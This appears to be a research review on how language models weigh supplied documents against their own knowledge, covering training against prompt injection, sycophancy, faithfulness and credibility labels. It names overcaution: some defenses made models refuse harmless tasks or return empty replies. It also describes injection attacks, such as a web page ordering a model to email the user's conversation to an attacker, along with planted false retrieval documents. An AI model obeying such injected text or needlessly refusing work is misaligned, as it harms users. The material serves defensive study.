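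*Consistency training* has a similar gap. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and trains the model to answer the second as it answered the first. The target is the model's own earlier answer, so r is 1 by construction. The tests measure how often the model picks the user's suggestion and how accurate it is without one, but not whether it also ignores correct suggestions.

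Other researchers have included some of the opposite cases. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) trains models that take audio input on 3,750 examples of resisting misleading feedback and 1,250 aimed at the opposite behavior. If the feedback in the smaller group is right, r is 0.75 and the best fixed habit has a loss of 0.56, so the model can still lower its loss by weighing the feedback. However, the paper evaluates the training mainly by how much it reduces susceptibility to misleading feedback.

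The trade-off also appears in methods that involve no training. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these claims were true corrections of the model's errors and half were false, so a model that accepted only the true ones would score 50%. Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of the false claims from the trusted source. Prompts and steering designed to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to follow trusted sources. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy had a similar effect, which suggests that part of the trade-off comes from mechanisms that the two behaviors share. However, balanced training improved both sides for Llama 3.1 70B, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit.

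The size of the trade-off may also depend on how much the model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the errors that models correct after a challenge and the right answers they abandon, and finds that the balance changes with the length of the reply. Even a challenge with no new information can help a model find its mistake if it has room to reason. A model that has learned to ignore every challenge would lose those corrections.

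## Does training against injected instructions also protect against false claims?

A hostile document can contain instructions as well as false claims. For example, a web page might include a line telling the model to email the user's conversation to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and several groups train models to ignore such instructions. A model can learn to ignore them and still accept everything else on the page as true.

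### Authority and credibility

A source has authority over a model if the model should follow the source's instructions, and credibility if the source's statements are likely to be true. A calculator has no authority, but its results are highly credible. A user has authority over the task but can be wrong about who the first US president was.

Papers use these words differently. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval systems, follows information science in using "authority" to mean how much trust a source deserves, which is closer to the sense of "credibility" used here.

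A source can also receive authority from someone who has it. In an example from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a system tells the model to obey an authenticated permission checker, so the model must then follow the checker's decisions. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool's output.

### Separating instructions from data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, compare prompt injection to an old flaw in telephone networks. Payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone over the voice line, so anyone with a toy whistle of that pitch could make free calls. The fix was to send commands and voices through separate channels. (This Berkeley group is not the Chen, Zhang and Choi who studied conflicting passages.)

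In Chen and colleagues' method, structured queries, software puts the developer's instruction in one part of the language model's input and the data in another, with reserved separators between them. It also filters text that imitates the separators out of the data. To teach the model what the separators mean, Chen and colleagues add stray instructions to the data part of ordinary instruction-tuning examples and keep the answer to the real instruction as the target. They train with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

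### Ranking the sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, uses four levels of priority. The application developer's messages come first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and text from tools.

Their training data covers two cases. When a lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked ones, the model should follow it. To teach this, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, place the pieces at different levels, and train the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one or is unrelated to it, the target is usually the answer the model would have given without seeing that instruction. They treat every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore.

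Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, use a later version with separate system and developer levels and state the ranking as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and C_i the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

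If the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for Spanish, the model must reply with JSON in Spanish. If a web page then contains an instruction to write plain prose, no reply can satisfy all three instructions, so the rule drops the one from the web page. Taken literally, the rule would have the model follow a web page's instruction that doesn't conflict with any higher-priority one, whereas the 2024 version would ignore it.

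The formula applies only to instructions. A false basketball score on a web page doesn't constrain the reply, so it defines no set C_i and the ranking doesn't affect it.

### Preferring the answer to the real request

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that rewarding only the right answer barely changes how likely a model is to answer an injected instruction, because the model could write so many other replies. They therefore use the DPO loss, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Software can build these pairs from any set of instructions and answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the task (checking whether a number is prime) and then asks whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one is "No, dinosaurs are extinct."

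For Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with structured queries and −300 with SecAlign, while the preferred answers stayed about as likely.

A model can also answer both requests in one reply, and a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which part was wrong. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, score each token instead. The model writes a reply to an input that contains an injected order. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the same reply given a clean input, from which the order is missing. Token z_t receives the score

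$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid \text{clean input}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{input with the order})$$

with the preceding tokens of the reply included on both sides. Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### How well the training works

The training works well against attacks with a fixed wording. Structured queries reduced the success rate of all the manually written attacks to below 2%, and SecAlign reduced the rate to 0% for the ones it was tested on. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model under test, are much harder to stop, and the table gives their success rates.

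| Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | structured queries | 97% | 45% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | SecAlign | 97% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 98.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 98.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 97.9% | 9.0% |

The attacks and scoring differ between the three models, so only rows for the same model are comparable. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents a revision of SecAlign, whose measured attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B depends heavily on the test. The paper reports 6.4% for fixed attacks on one benchmark, while Peng and colleagues measured 28.9% on the same benchmark and 94.0% with an attacker trained specifically against the model. The 9.0% for SecOPD comes from the group that built it, and a newer attack may raise it too. *SecPO*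 (2026) searches for new attacks during training, which took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning while a second model generated new conflicts. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adjusted their attacks to the model's replies, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

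### Losses on ordinary tasks

The largest loss came when Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks that require using tools, the model went from completing 59.8% of harmless tasks to 6.2%. They attributed part of this drop to SecAlign always putting the injected instruction at the end of the data during training. The model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which in many agent tasks is the user's own request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty reply.

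Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data and uses the model's own earlier answers as targets. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the untrained model. This increase seems specific to Llama 3.3 70B and has no clear explanation. No score on the eight utility benchmarks fell by more than 2.7 points.

Other training has smaller or more scattered drawbacks. On two tests, Wallace and colleagues' model refused more harmless requests that were designed to look like attacks. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

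*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports much worse results for models trained on examples labelled harmless or malicious. The models rejected up to 90% of harmless tasks that came late in the prompt, compared with under 10% otherwise, and adding a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. If a defense only reacts to text that looks like an attack, a false sentence in an ordinary document won't trigger it.

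### What the rewarded answer takes from the document

In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. One search result contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker, and another reports that the team won 121–105. The training rewards a reply that ignores the instruction and says that the 76ers won 121–105. Both results have the lowest rank, but the model is supposed to use the score as evidence.

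If the second result falsely said that the 76ers had lost, the target would still be the answer the model would give without the injected order. Removing the order would leave the false score in place, so the target would become "No, they lost." SecAlign's preferred answer works the same way, because it answers the user's instruction from the data without the injected order.

The token scores in SecOPD show that the same update trains the model to ignore the order and to repeat the false claim. Suppose the frozen copy, which sees the false claim but not the order, gives "lost" a probability of 0.9, while the model in training gives it 0.6 because the order is also in its context. The score for "lost" is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, so training makes the false answer more likely. If the model instead gives probability 0.3 to a token that begins to obey the order, and the frozen copy gives that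 token 0.001, the score is about −5.7, so training makes the token less likely.

These numbers are invented, and the real training data contains few deliberate falsehoods. The training may therefore leave a model's trust in documents roughly unchanged. It does teach the model to treat commands as text. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of sentences that were commands, the original Llama 3.3 70B paraphrased 19.8% correctly and the Meta-SecAlign version 78.9%.

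Developers could insert false sentences instead of orders and reward the answer the model gives when those sentences are absent, much as Tu and colleagues rewarded the true answer when the documents were false. But a model can recognize an order in the data part by its form and position, which don't distinguish a false sentence from a true one.

Chen and colleagues describe their security training as "orthogonal" to training for other human preferences, including truthfulness. Their evidence is that models with ordinary preference training remain vulnerable to injection. They did not test whether security training affects truthfulness.

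### What OpenAI's rules say about tool output

Both OpenAI papers give tool output low authority. Guo and colleagues write that "Tool messages are untrusted inputs." As an alternative to training, Wallace and colleagues tried a system message that assigns low priority to text from tools, including "uploaded and retrieved documents". In both papers, the ranking determines which instructions the model should follow. Neither paper gives a rule for deciding whether a statement in a document is true, and a model that took "untrusted" to mean "probably false" could not answer the question about the 76ers.

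*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the hierarchy and argues that researchers should measure deference to sources separately. It also recommends testing whether a model still uses correct evidence.

A model's trust in a source's claims and its obedience to that source's instructions may still affect each other. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports cases in which models reversed the intended ranking. It speculates that models learn to give tool output too much weight because that output is usually correct in training, often more so than the user or the model's memory. If so, trusting a tool's claims can lead a model to give the tool authority it shouldn't have, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

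### Tests that include both orders and false claims

No published study appears to have tested the same model before and after training against prompt injection on both injected instructions and false claims that contain no instructions. A few studies are relevant.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested finished models that write compliance documents and found that they resisted orders to override their instructions fairly well. But attacks that falsified information succeeded nearly 100% of the time for most models, and nearly half the time for the most robust one, Claude Sonnet. This is the clearest sign that a model can resist injected instructions without resisting false claims. However, the falsification attacks tell the model that some information is wrong and needs changing, so they combine a claim with a request. The study also can't show what the models' security training contributed.

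*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies documents planted to make a retrieval system give a chosen wrong answer. Some order the model to give that answer, while others can work without an explicit order. Citing earlier work, Jin and colleagues write that models trained with structured queries or Meta-SecAlign remain vulnerable to strong prompt injection. They also found that detectors for injected orders worked much worse when the documents omitted the orders or paraphrased them to disguise them.

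Their own defense removes groups of unusually similar documents, whether or not they contain instructions, because attackers tend to plant several versions of the same text. On one set of questions, this cut an attack's success rate from 97% to 6%.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) tested a defense that compares the answers drawn from different documents, evaluating it separately against injected instructions and false passages. The results were largely the same for both. This is plausible, because a document that leads to an odd answer stands out whether it contains an instruction or a false claim. But the defense works outside the model, so these results don't show what training can do.

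Newer benchmarks test models on false data that contains no injected instructions. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) runs a real tool and then replaces its result with a plausible wrong one, such as an outdated summary or a faulty unit conversion. Running this benchmark on a model before and after SecAlign-style training would provide much of the missing evidence.

Such a test would need to record what the model does as well as what it says it believes. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models in simulated tasks with tools sometimes acted on false notices they had explicitly said they distrusted. Warning the models in advance gave only partial protection.

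## Does greater faithfulness make a model easier to mislead?

If training makes a model follow its context more often without making it better at telling true documents from false ones, the model will repeat more falsehoods. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the context is right.

### Following at a fixed rate

Take only the conflicts in which one source is right and the other is wrong. Let c be the share in which the context is right, and suppose the model follows the context with the same probability f every time. Its accuracy is

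$$A(f) = cf + (1-c)(1-f) = (1-c) + (2c-1)f$$

This is linear in f, so the best fixed policy is to always follow the context if c is above one half and never follow it if c is below one half. At c = 0.7, always following the context scores 0.70, while following it 80% of the time scores 0.62.

Faithfulness training can raise overall accuracy while making a model easier to mislead. If the context is right in 90% of conflicts, raising f, the rate at which the model follows the context, from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 0.58 to 0.82. In the 10% of conflicts where the context is wrong, accuracy falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

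### When a detector pays

A model can do better than the line if it follows right contexts more often than wrong ones. Suppose a detector (a separate program or the model's own judgment) accepts a fraction h of right contexts and a fraction a of wrong ones. Accuracy is then ch + (1 − c)(1 − a). The table uses h = 0.9 and a = 0.3.

| Share of conflicts where the context is right | Never follow | Always follow | Detector |
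|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The detector beats always following when the wrong contexts it rejects outnumber the right ones it rejects:

$$(1-c)(1-a) > c(1-h), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c}{1-c} < \frac{1-a}{1-h}$$

Here the ratio on the right is 0.7/0.1, or 7, so the detector does better than always following the context when c is below 0.875, and better than never following it when c is above 0.25. When most contexts are right, rejecting fewer right ones helps more than accepting fewer wrong ones. Halving the share of wrong contexts the detector accepts would raise the upper limit only to 0.895, while halving the share of right contexts it rejects would raise it to 0.933.

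The argument assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If following a wrong context does nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one, the upper limit rises from 0.875 to 0.984. The argument also leaves out abstention and cases where both sources are wrong.

The least realistic assumption is that anyone knows c, the share of conflicts in which the context is right. This differs from the share of all documents that are right, and it falls as the model's memory improves. Suppose 95% of documents are right, the model alone is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The context is then right in about 83% of conflicts. If the model alone is right 95% of the time, that share drops to 50%, and always following the context no longer has an advantage. An attacker who plants documents lowers c further and can also write them to get past the detector.

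### The same facts in different tasks

In the arithmetic, every conflict is a question with a true answer, but some tasks require the model to answer from the passage and others from memory. Besides the context-only and memory-only tasks described earlier, Sun and colleagues had models copy a sentence from a passage, combine information from the passage and memory, or reconcile two passages that disagreed.

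Each question came with several versions of the passage. For example, if a model believed that boulders thrown out by an asteroid impact had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one version gave the same cause. A plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributed them to a dance party. Another version added an explanation to the plausible contradiction.

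Conflict between context and memory barely affected copying. On memory-only tasks, where the prompt told the model to ignore all the context it had been given, higher-quality passages did more harm. The table gives exact-match scores for the open models.

| Model | Passage agrees | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 51.4 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
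| OLMo2-7B | 55.7 | 31.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5 | 50.4 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 62.5 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 48.4 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's scores followed the same order on the three versions reported for it. The questions had four options, so a score of 4.1 is far below chance, and the passage must have pulled the model toward one particular answer.

Adding an explanation to the passage raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on context-only tasks from 70.2 to 85.5 but cut its score on memory-only tasks from 25.7 to 4.1. Firmer instructions helped only a little. When the passage was a plausible contradiction, Mistral-7B scored 18.5 on memory-only tasks with the weakest wording and 23.1 with the most forceful. With that same forceful wording, it scored 55.1 when the passage agreed with its memory. On tasks that needed both answers, none of the five open models gave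 exactly the right pair more than 2.1% of the time when the passage was a plausible contradiction.

These results don't measure deception directly, because the plausible contradictions aren't necessarily false. Sun and colleagues took them from datasets in which a question has two or more supported answers. For example, one question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The answer is fishing according to one passage, while according to another, many residents work in IT, medicine and other fields. On a memory-only task, the answer counted as correct is whichever one the model already believed. The tests therefore show that a good passage displaces a belief even when the model is told to ignore the passage, and a well-written false passage would probably do the same.

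### Wrong numbers in real documents

ClashEval, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has a true answer for every question. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names to varying degrees, for example changing Bob Green to Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

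The benchmark counts two kinds of error. Context bias means adopting a wrong answer from the document when the model's own answer was right, and prior bias means keeping a wrong answer when the document was right. The first three columns below come from the benchmark. The last column shows the largest c at which the model's own judgment beats always copying the document, calculated by applying the break-even condition to the first three.

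| Model | Follows a right document | Follows a wrong document | Keeps its own right answer | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 0.50 |

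The rows don't add up to 100% because models sometimes gave neither answer. Claude Opus, an early 2024 model, accepts right and wrong documents at almost the same rates as the invented detector above. The break-even values are a little low because they compare each model with one that copies documents perfectly, and real models also misread documents.

The paper reports a context bias of 15.7% for Claude Opus, but the model followed 31.3% of the wrong documents. For every model, the reported rate is almost exactly half the rate in the table, apparently because it is calculated over all conflicts, including the half in which the document was right. This contradicts the paper's definition and makes the models appear to follow wrong documents half as often as they did. The abstract's claim that models override correct knowledge "over 60% of the time" holds for only two of the six models.

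The right policy also depends on the subject. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions and 57.8% of the drug-dose questions correctly. If 95% of documents were right and errors were independent, the document would be right in more than 99% of conflicts about news and about 93% of conflicts about doses, so copying it would be the better policy for both. But if repeating a wrong dose did nine times the harm of ignoring a right one, GPT-4o's break-even for doses would rise to about 97%. Because 93% is below that, GPT-4o would do better to use its own judgment on doses.

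Wu and colleagues also built a simple detector. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the detector keeps the answer whose probability ranks higher relative to the model's usual levels. With the detector, GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of wrong documents it followed fell from about 61% to 21%, while the share of right documents it overrode with memory rose from 4% to 17%. At those rates, the detector helps only if the document is right in fewer than about three quarters of conflicts.

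Surrounding the document with four similar ones affected two models very differently. GPT-4o followed wrong documents less often (down from 58.2% to 38.3%) and correct ones almost as often as before. Claude Opus kept its own correct answers barely more often, and its use of correct documents fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have rerun the full ClashEval comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on some of the ClashEval questions, and the model answered 85.3% correctly with a true passage and 12.0% with a false one. Without a passage, it answered only 20.0% correctly, so even an equal mix of true and false passages helped on these questions. Averaged over six question sets, however, the model scored 51.7% with the same mix and 59.0% with no passage, so passages that are right half the time can lower accuracy when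 the model can answer many of the questions from memory.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested how small Qwen, Phi and Llama models answer questions when given a misleading passage and the option to decline. Of the 2,350 answers, excluding declined questions, 59.6% repeated the name planted in the passage, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct from memory.

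More capable models don't seem to be harder to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested Qwen3 base models with misleading examples in the prompt. The larger models generally learned better from examples but resisted misleading ones less. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much more capable model, kept to reality in only 13.56% of cases. Teaching a false pattern through examples differs from stating a false fact in a document, but the risk is similar. A model that learns more readily from its context is also more easily misled when that context is wrong.

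### Before and after faithfulness training

The most direct test would be to give a model false or harmful documents and ask it for the truth, both before and after faithfulness training. The main papers on faithfulness training don't report such a test. Zhang and colleagues say earlier training of this kind focused mainly on responses that are correct according to the given context, which is also how those papers score success.

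Bi and colleagues' results partly answer the question, however, because their test passages are false. They tested Context-DPO on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers and counted the replies that contained the false answer and those that contained the true one. The table gives both shares, which can overlap because a reply can contain both answers.

| Model | False answer, before → after | True answer, before → after |
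|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 50.8 → 88.9 | 40.9 → 1.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 60.7 → 98.4 | 69.5 → 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 → 94.7 | 56.8 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 → 92.5 | 56.3 → 13.2 |

The training made Llama3-8B much more faithful to its context but also easier to mislead, since the model went from mentioning the truth in most replies to mentioning it in fewer than one in ten. Bi and colleagues recommend such training as standard practice. They write in their ethics statement that the methods are meant to keep models from generating "harmful or misleading information", but they tested truthfulness only on questions without documents.

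The effect may not extend to every kind of false passage. In the tests by Si and colleagues described earlier, Context-DPO made Llama3-8B less likely to follow FaithEval's false passages, while CANOE made it more likely to. Swapped names and multiple-choice questions are also very different from a persuasive article about a dangerous treatment, and nobody has published results for either method on such articles.

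*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) comes closest to the missing test. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, on the ConFiQA questions in which every link of the chain conflicts with the facts. One version received ordinary training with retrieved passages, while the other, Knowledgeable-R1, was trained with a method that also strengthens the model's use of its memory. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

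| Version | Right context | Wrong context | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.7 | 13.5 | 26.8 |
| Trained with retrieved passages | 77.6 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 | 43.9 | 36.2 |

Ordinary training with passages improved the model's use of correct contexts and doubled its accuracy when the context was wrong. A model can therefore get better at using correct contexts without becoming easier to mislead. This is probably because the training rewarded true answers, whereas Context-DPO rewards whatever answer the passage gives. Some of the gain came from better recall, since accuracy without context rose by about 5 points.

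Knowledgeable-R1 lost 2.5 points of accuracy on right contexts and gained 17 on wrong ones. By the same arithmetic as before, that is a net gain unless the context is right in more than about 87% of cases. Oddly, its accuracy was higher with a wrong context than with none. The true details left in an altered passage may have helped, as they did in Neeman and colleagues' experiments.

*Beyond Belief* reports that a model trained only on genuine requests in a tool-using format became more willing to act than the untrained model. The cause was practice at complying with legitimate messages; the training included no instruction to trust documents. Examples in which the context always deserves a response may make a model less cautious even if they are all true.

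### When the document is the whole task

The best reply to these worries is that resisting the context doesn't help in many tasks, like the contract summary mentioned at the start. In these closed tasks, the right answer is by definition the one in the document, so c is 1. Always following the context then scores 1, and the detector can only lower the score, here to 0.9.

*MisleadQA* (2026) asks the same 959 questions under two prompts. Giving the answer planted in a false passage is an error under the ordinary prompt, but it is the expected response under a prompt that tells the model to be faithful to its context. If a false passage and an accurate one appear together, the faithful response is to abstain. The faithfulness prompt changes several things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one instruction.

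Models still fail at closed tasks, and some failures may come from safety training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training leads models to override the supplied material without saying so. Leaving safety examples out of post-training made the models more faithful, mostly on safety-related items, but substantially less aligned by the paper's measure. If the paper is right, faithfulness training removes some resistance that developers added on purpose.

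The reply is weaker when a request looks like a closed task but someone will use the answer to make a decision. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions that ask what a set of trials shows about a treatment. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely gave the same conclusions as they had for the real treatment. One model suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. When the prompt urged skepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model.

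Many of these answers are correct readings of the trials, since each question asks what "these studies" show and the altered studies do report a benefit. But they could be lethal as advice to a patient. Mo and colleagues write that the right boundary between faithfulness and safety is unclear, and they decline to say how a model should respond in every such case. A model could be both faithful and safe by reporting the finding and adding that mustard gas is a poison, but the nine models rarely expressed any doubt.

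## What information would let a model be both faithful and robust?

A contradiction between a document and a model's memory looks the same whether the document corrects an error or introduces one. To choose well, a model needs to know how likely each source is to be right about the question at hand. Let b be the probability that the model's own answer is right, and r the probability that the document's answer is. If the sources err independently and exactly one of them is right, the probability that memory is the right one is

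$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)\,r}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when b is greater than r. Suppose the document is right 95% of the time. A model that is 90% likely to be right should follow the document, because its memory is right in only 32% of such conflicts. A model that is 99% likely to be right should keep its answer, because its memory is right in 84% of them. These estimates have to be accurate. A model that assigns 99% confidence to facts it gets right 80% of the time will keep answers that are right in only 17% of conflicts.

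None of this matters when the prompt names the source to use, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments, because the right answer is then whatever that source supports.

### Labels for reliable sources

Labels on documents are the most direct way to supply r. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of low, medium or high credibility in front of each document and trained models to use it. The label starts from the document's relevance to the question, R, on a scale from 1 to 3. It drops a level for each set period within T, the time between publication and the question, and it can't exceed the reliability of the source, S:

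$$\mathrm{Cred} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/\text{period}\rfloor,\ 1),\ S\big)$$

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models to produce explanations of the right answers that referred to the labels, using examples written by GPT-3.5. The training labels reflected only relevance, so the tests with outdated and fake documents also show whether the models' ability to use labels carries over to documents with other problems.

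In a news test, each question had four options, one genuine article and up to three fakes that language models had written to support a wrong option. The fakes carried a low source reliability. The table gives accuracy with three fakes. (The Mistral scores before training are for its instruction-tuned version.)

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Trained to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|
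| Llama-2-7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

With labels in the prompt but no training, both Llama models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Training more than doubled their scores, but they still missed more than half of the questions, even though only one article came from a reliable source. ChatGPT's score rose from 23.1% to 40.8% with labels alone, so stronger models may need less help.

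Mistaken labels lower scores substantially. On MuSiQue, where each question needs several passages, the trained Llama-2-7B scored 34.0% with labels from a retriever and 62.6% with perfect ones. On 2WikiMHQA, the scores were 56.2% and 69.8%. Perfect labels mark exactly the passages that hold the evidence, so they come close to showing the model where the answer is.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, avoid training by changing attention instead. If document i has a credibility score s_i, the software multiplies the attention that chosen heads give to its tokens by

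$$\bar s_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

and rescales the weights to add up to one. To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues apply this edit to one head at a time on 100 questions that come with a false document, and rank the heads by how much the edit lowers the probability of the false answer.

The test of the method used four retrieved documents and one false news story written by GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, Llama3-8B scored 55.7% with no documents, 64.3% with the four retrieved ones, and 36.8% with the false story added. The table shows how much of this loss each way of using the scores recovered.

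| Use of the scores | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Deleting low-scored documents | not reported | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 64.4 | 62.2 |

If the credibility scores were perfect, deleting low-scoring documents would leave just the four retrieved ones, for a result of 64.3, so CrAM would have no advantage. CrAM helps when the scores contain mistakes, because a document scored too low still reaches the model through the unedited heads. Some of the gain may also come from the false stories, which can contain the right answer. Deng and colleagues note that this happens in a story claiming the first Nobel Prize in Physics went "not" to Roentgen but to Einstein.

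A forged score would do much more damage. If four honest documents score 7 and a forged one scores 10, the formula gives the honest documents a weight of 0 and the forgery a weight of 1 in every edited head. Pan and colleagues' rule is harder to manipulate, because a fake date or a text tuned to match the question can't raise a document above the reliability of its source. Its protection then depends on who assigns that reliability and how. Neither group deliberately gives a false document a high score in its main experiments.

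### One false document out of five

Agreement among documents is evidence even when nobody can vouch for them individually. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, do not rely on search rank or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. Their method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so a false document can't affect how the model reads the others.

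Suppose a search for the number of World Cups Argentina has won returns five documents, and the model answers from each one separately. It answers "three" from the first, second and fourth. The third is about stadiums, so the model replies that it doesn't know. An attacker planted the fifth, and the model answers "four" from it. The correct answer, "three", wins the vote 3 to 1.

The guarantee comes from counting only the honest documents. In this example, they give "three" a lead of 3 to 0, and each planted document can add at most one vote to a rival, whatever it contains. An answer is certain to win if its lead among the honest documents is larger than the number of planted ones. Each planted document also pushes the lowest-ranked honest one out of the results.

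| Documents | Honest votes for "three" and its best rival | Worst case after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate, one irrelevant, one planted | 3–0 | 3–1 |
| Two accurate, one irrelevant, two planted | 2–0 | 2–2 |
| Two accurate, one outdated ("two"), one irrelevant, one planted | 2–1 | 2–2 |

In the last row, a single planted document removes the guarantee because a legitimate but outdated article has already narrowed the lead.

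Free-form answers are hard to count as votes, so Xiang and colleagues offer two other ways to combine them. One counts keywords, at most once per answer, keeps those that reach a threshold, and has the model answer again using only those. The other adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate runs, so no document can add more than 1 to any token's total. The keyword threshold is the smaller of 3 and 0.2 times the number of documents that produced an answer. With ten answers it is 2, so a word from a single document is dropped. With four, as in the Argentina example, it is 0.8, so "four" would reach the final prompt along with "three". A system that retrieves only five documents would need a stricter setting.

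Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, with ten search results per question. Ordinary retrieval scored 69% without an attack, 16% when one result was a planted false passage, and 5% when one contained an injected instruction. The keyword method scored 71%, 72%, and 72% under the same conditions. Its guaranteed accuracy against any single malicious passage was 38%, which is much lower because it assumes the worst possible passage for every question.

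The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It also did worse on longer text. When it used keywords, the scores another model gave Mistral's biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. The guarantee no longer holds when five of ten documents are malicious. The method as it stands also doesn't suit questions that require combining documents, since no single document holds the answer.

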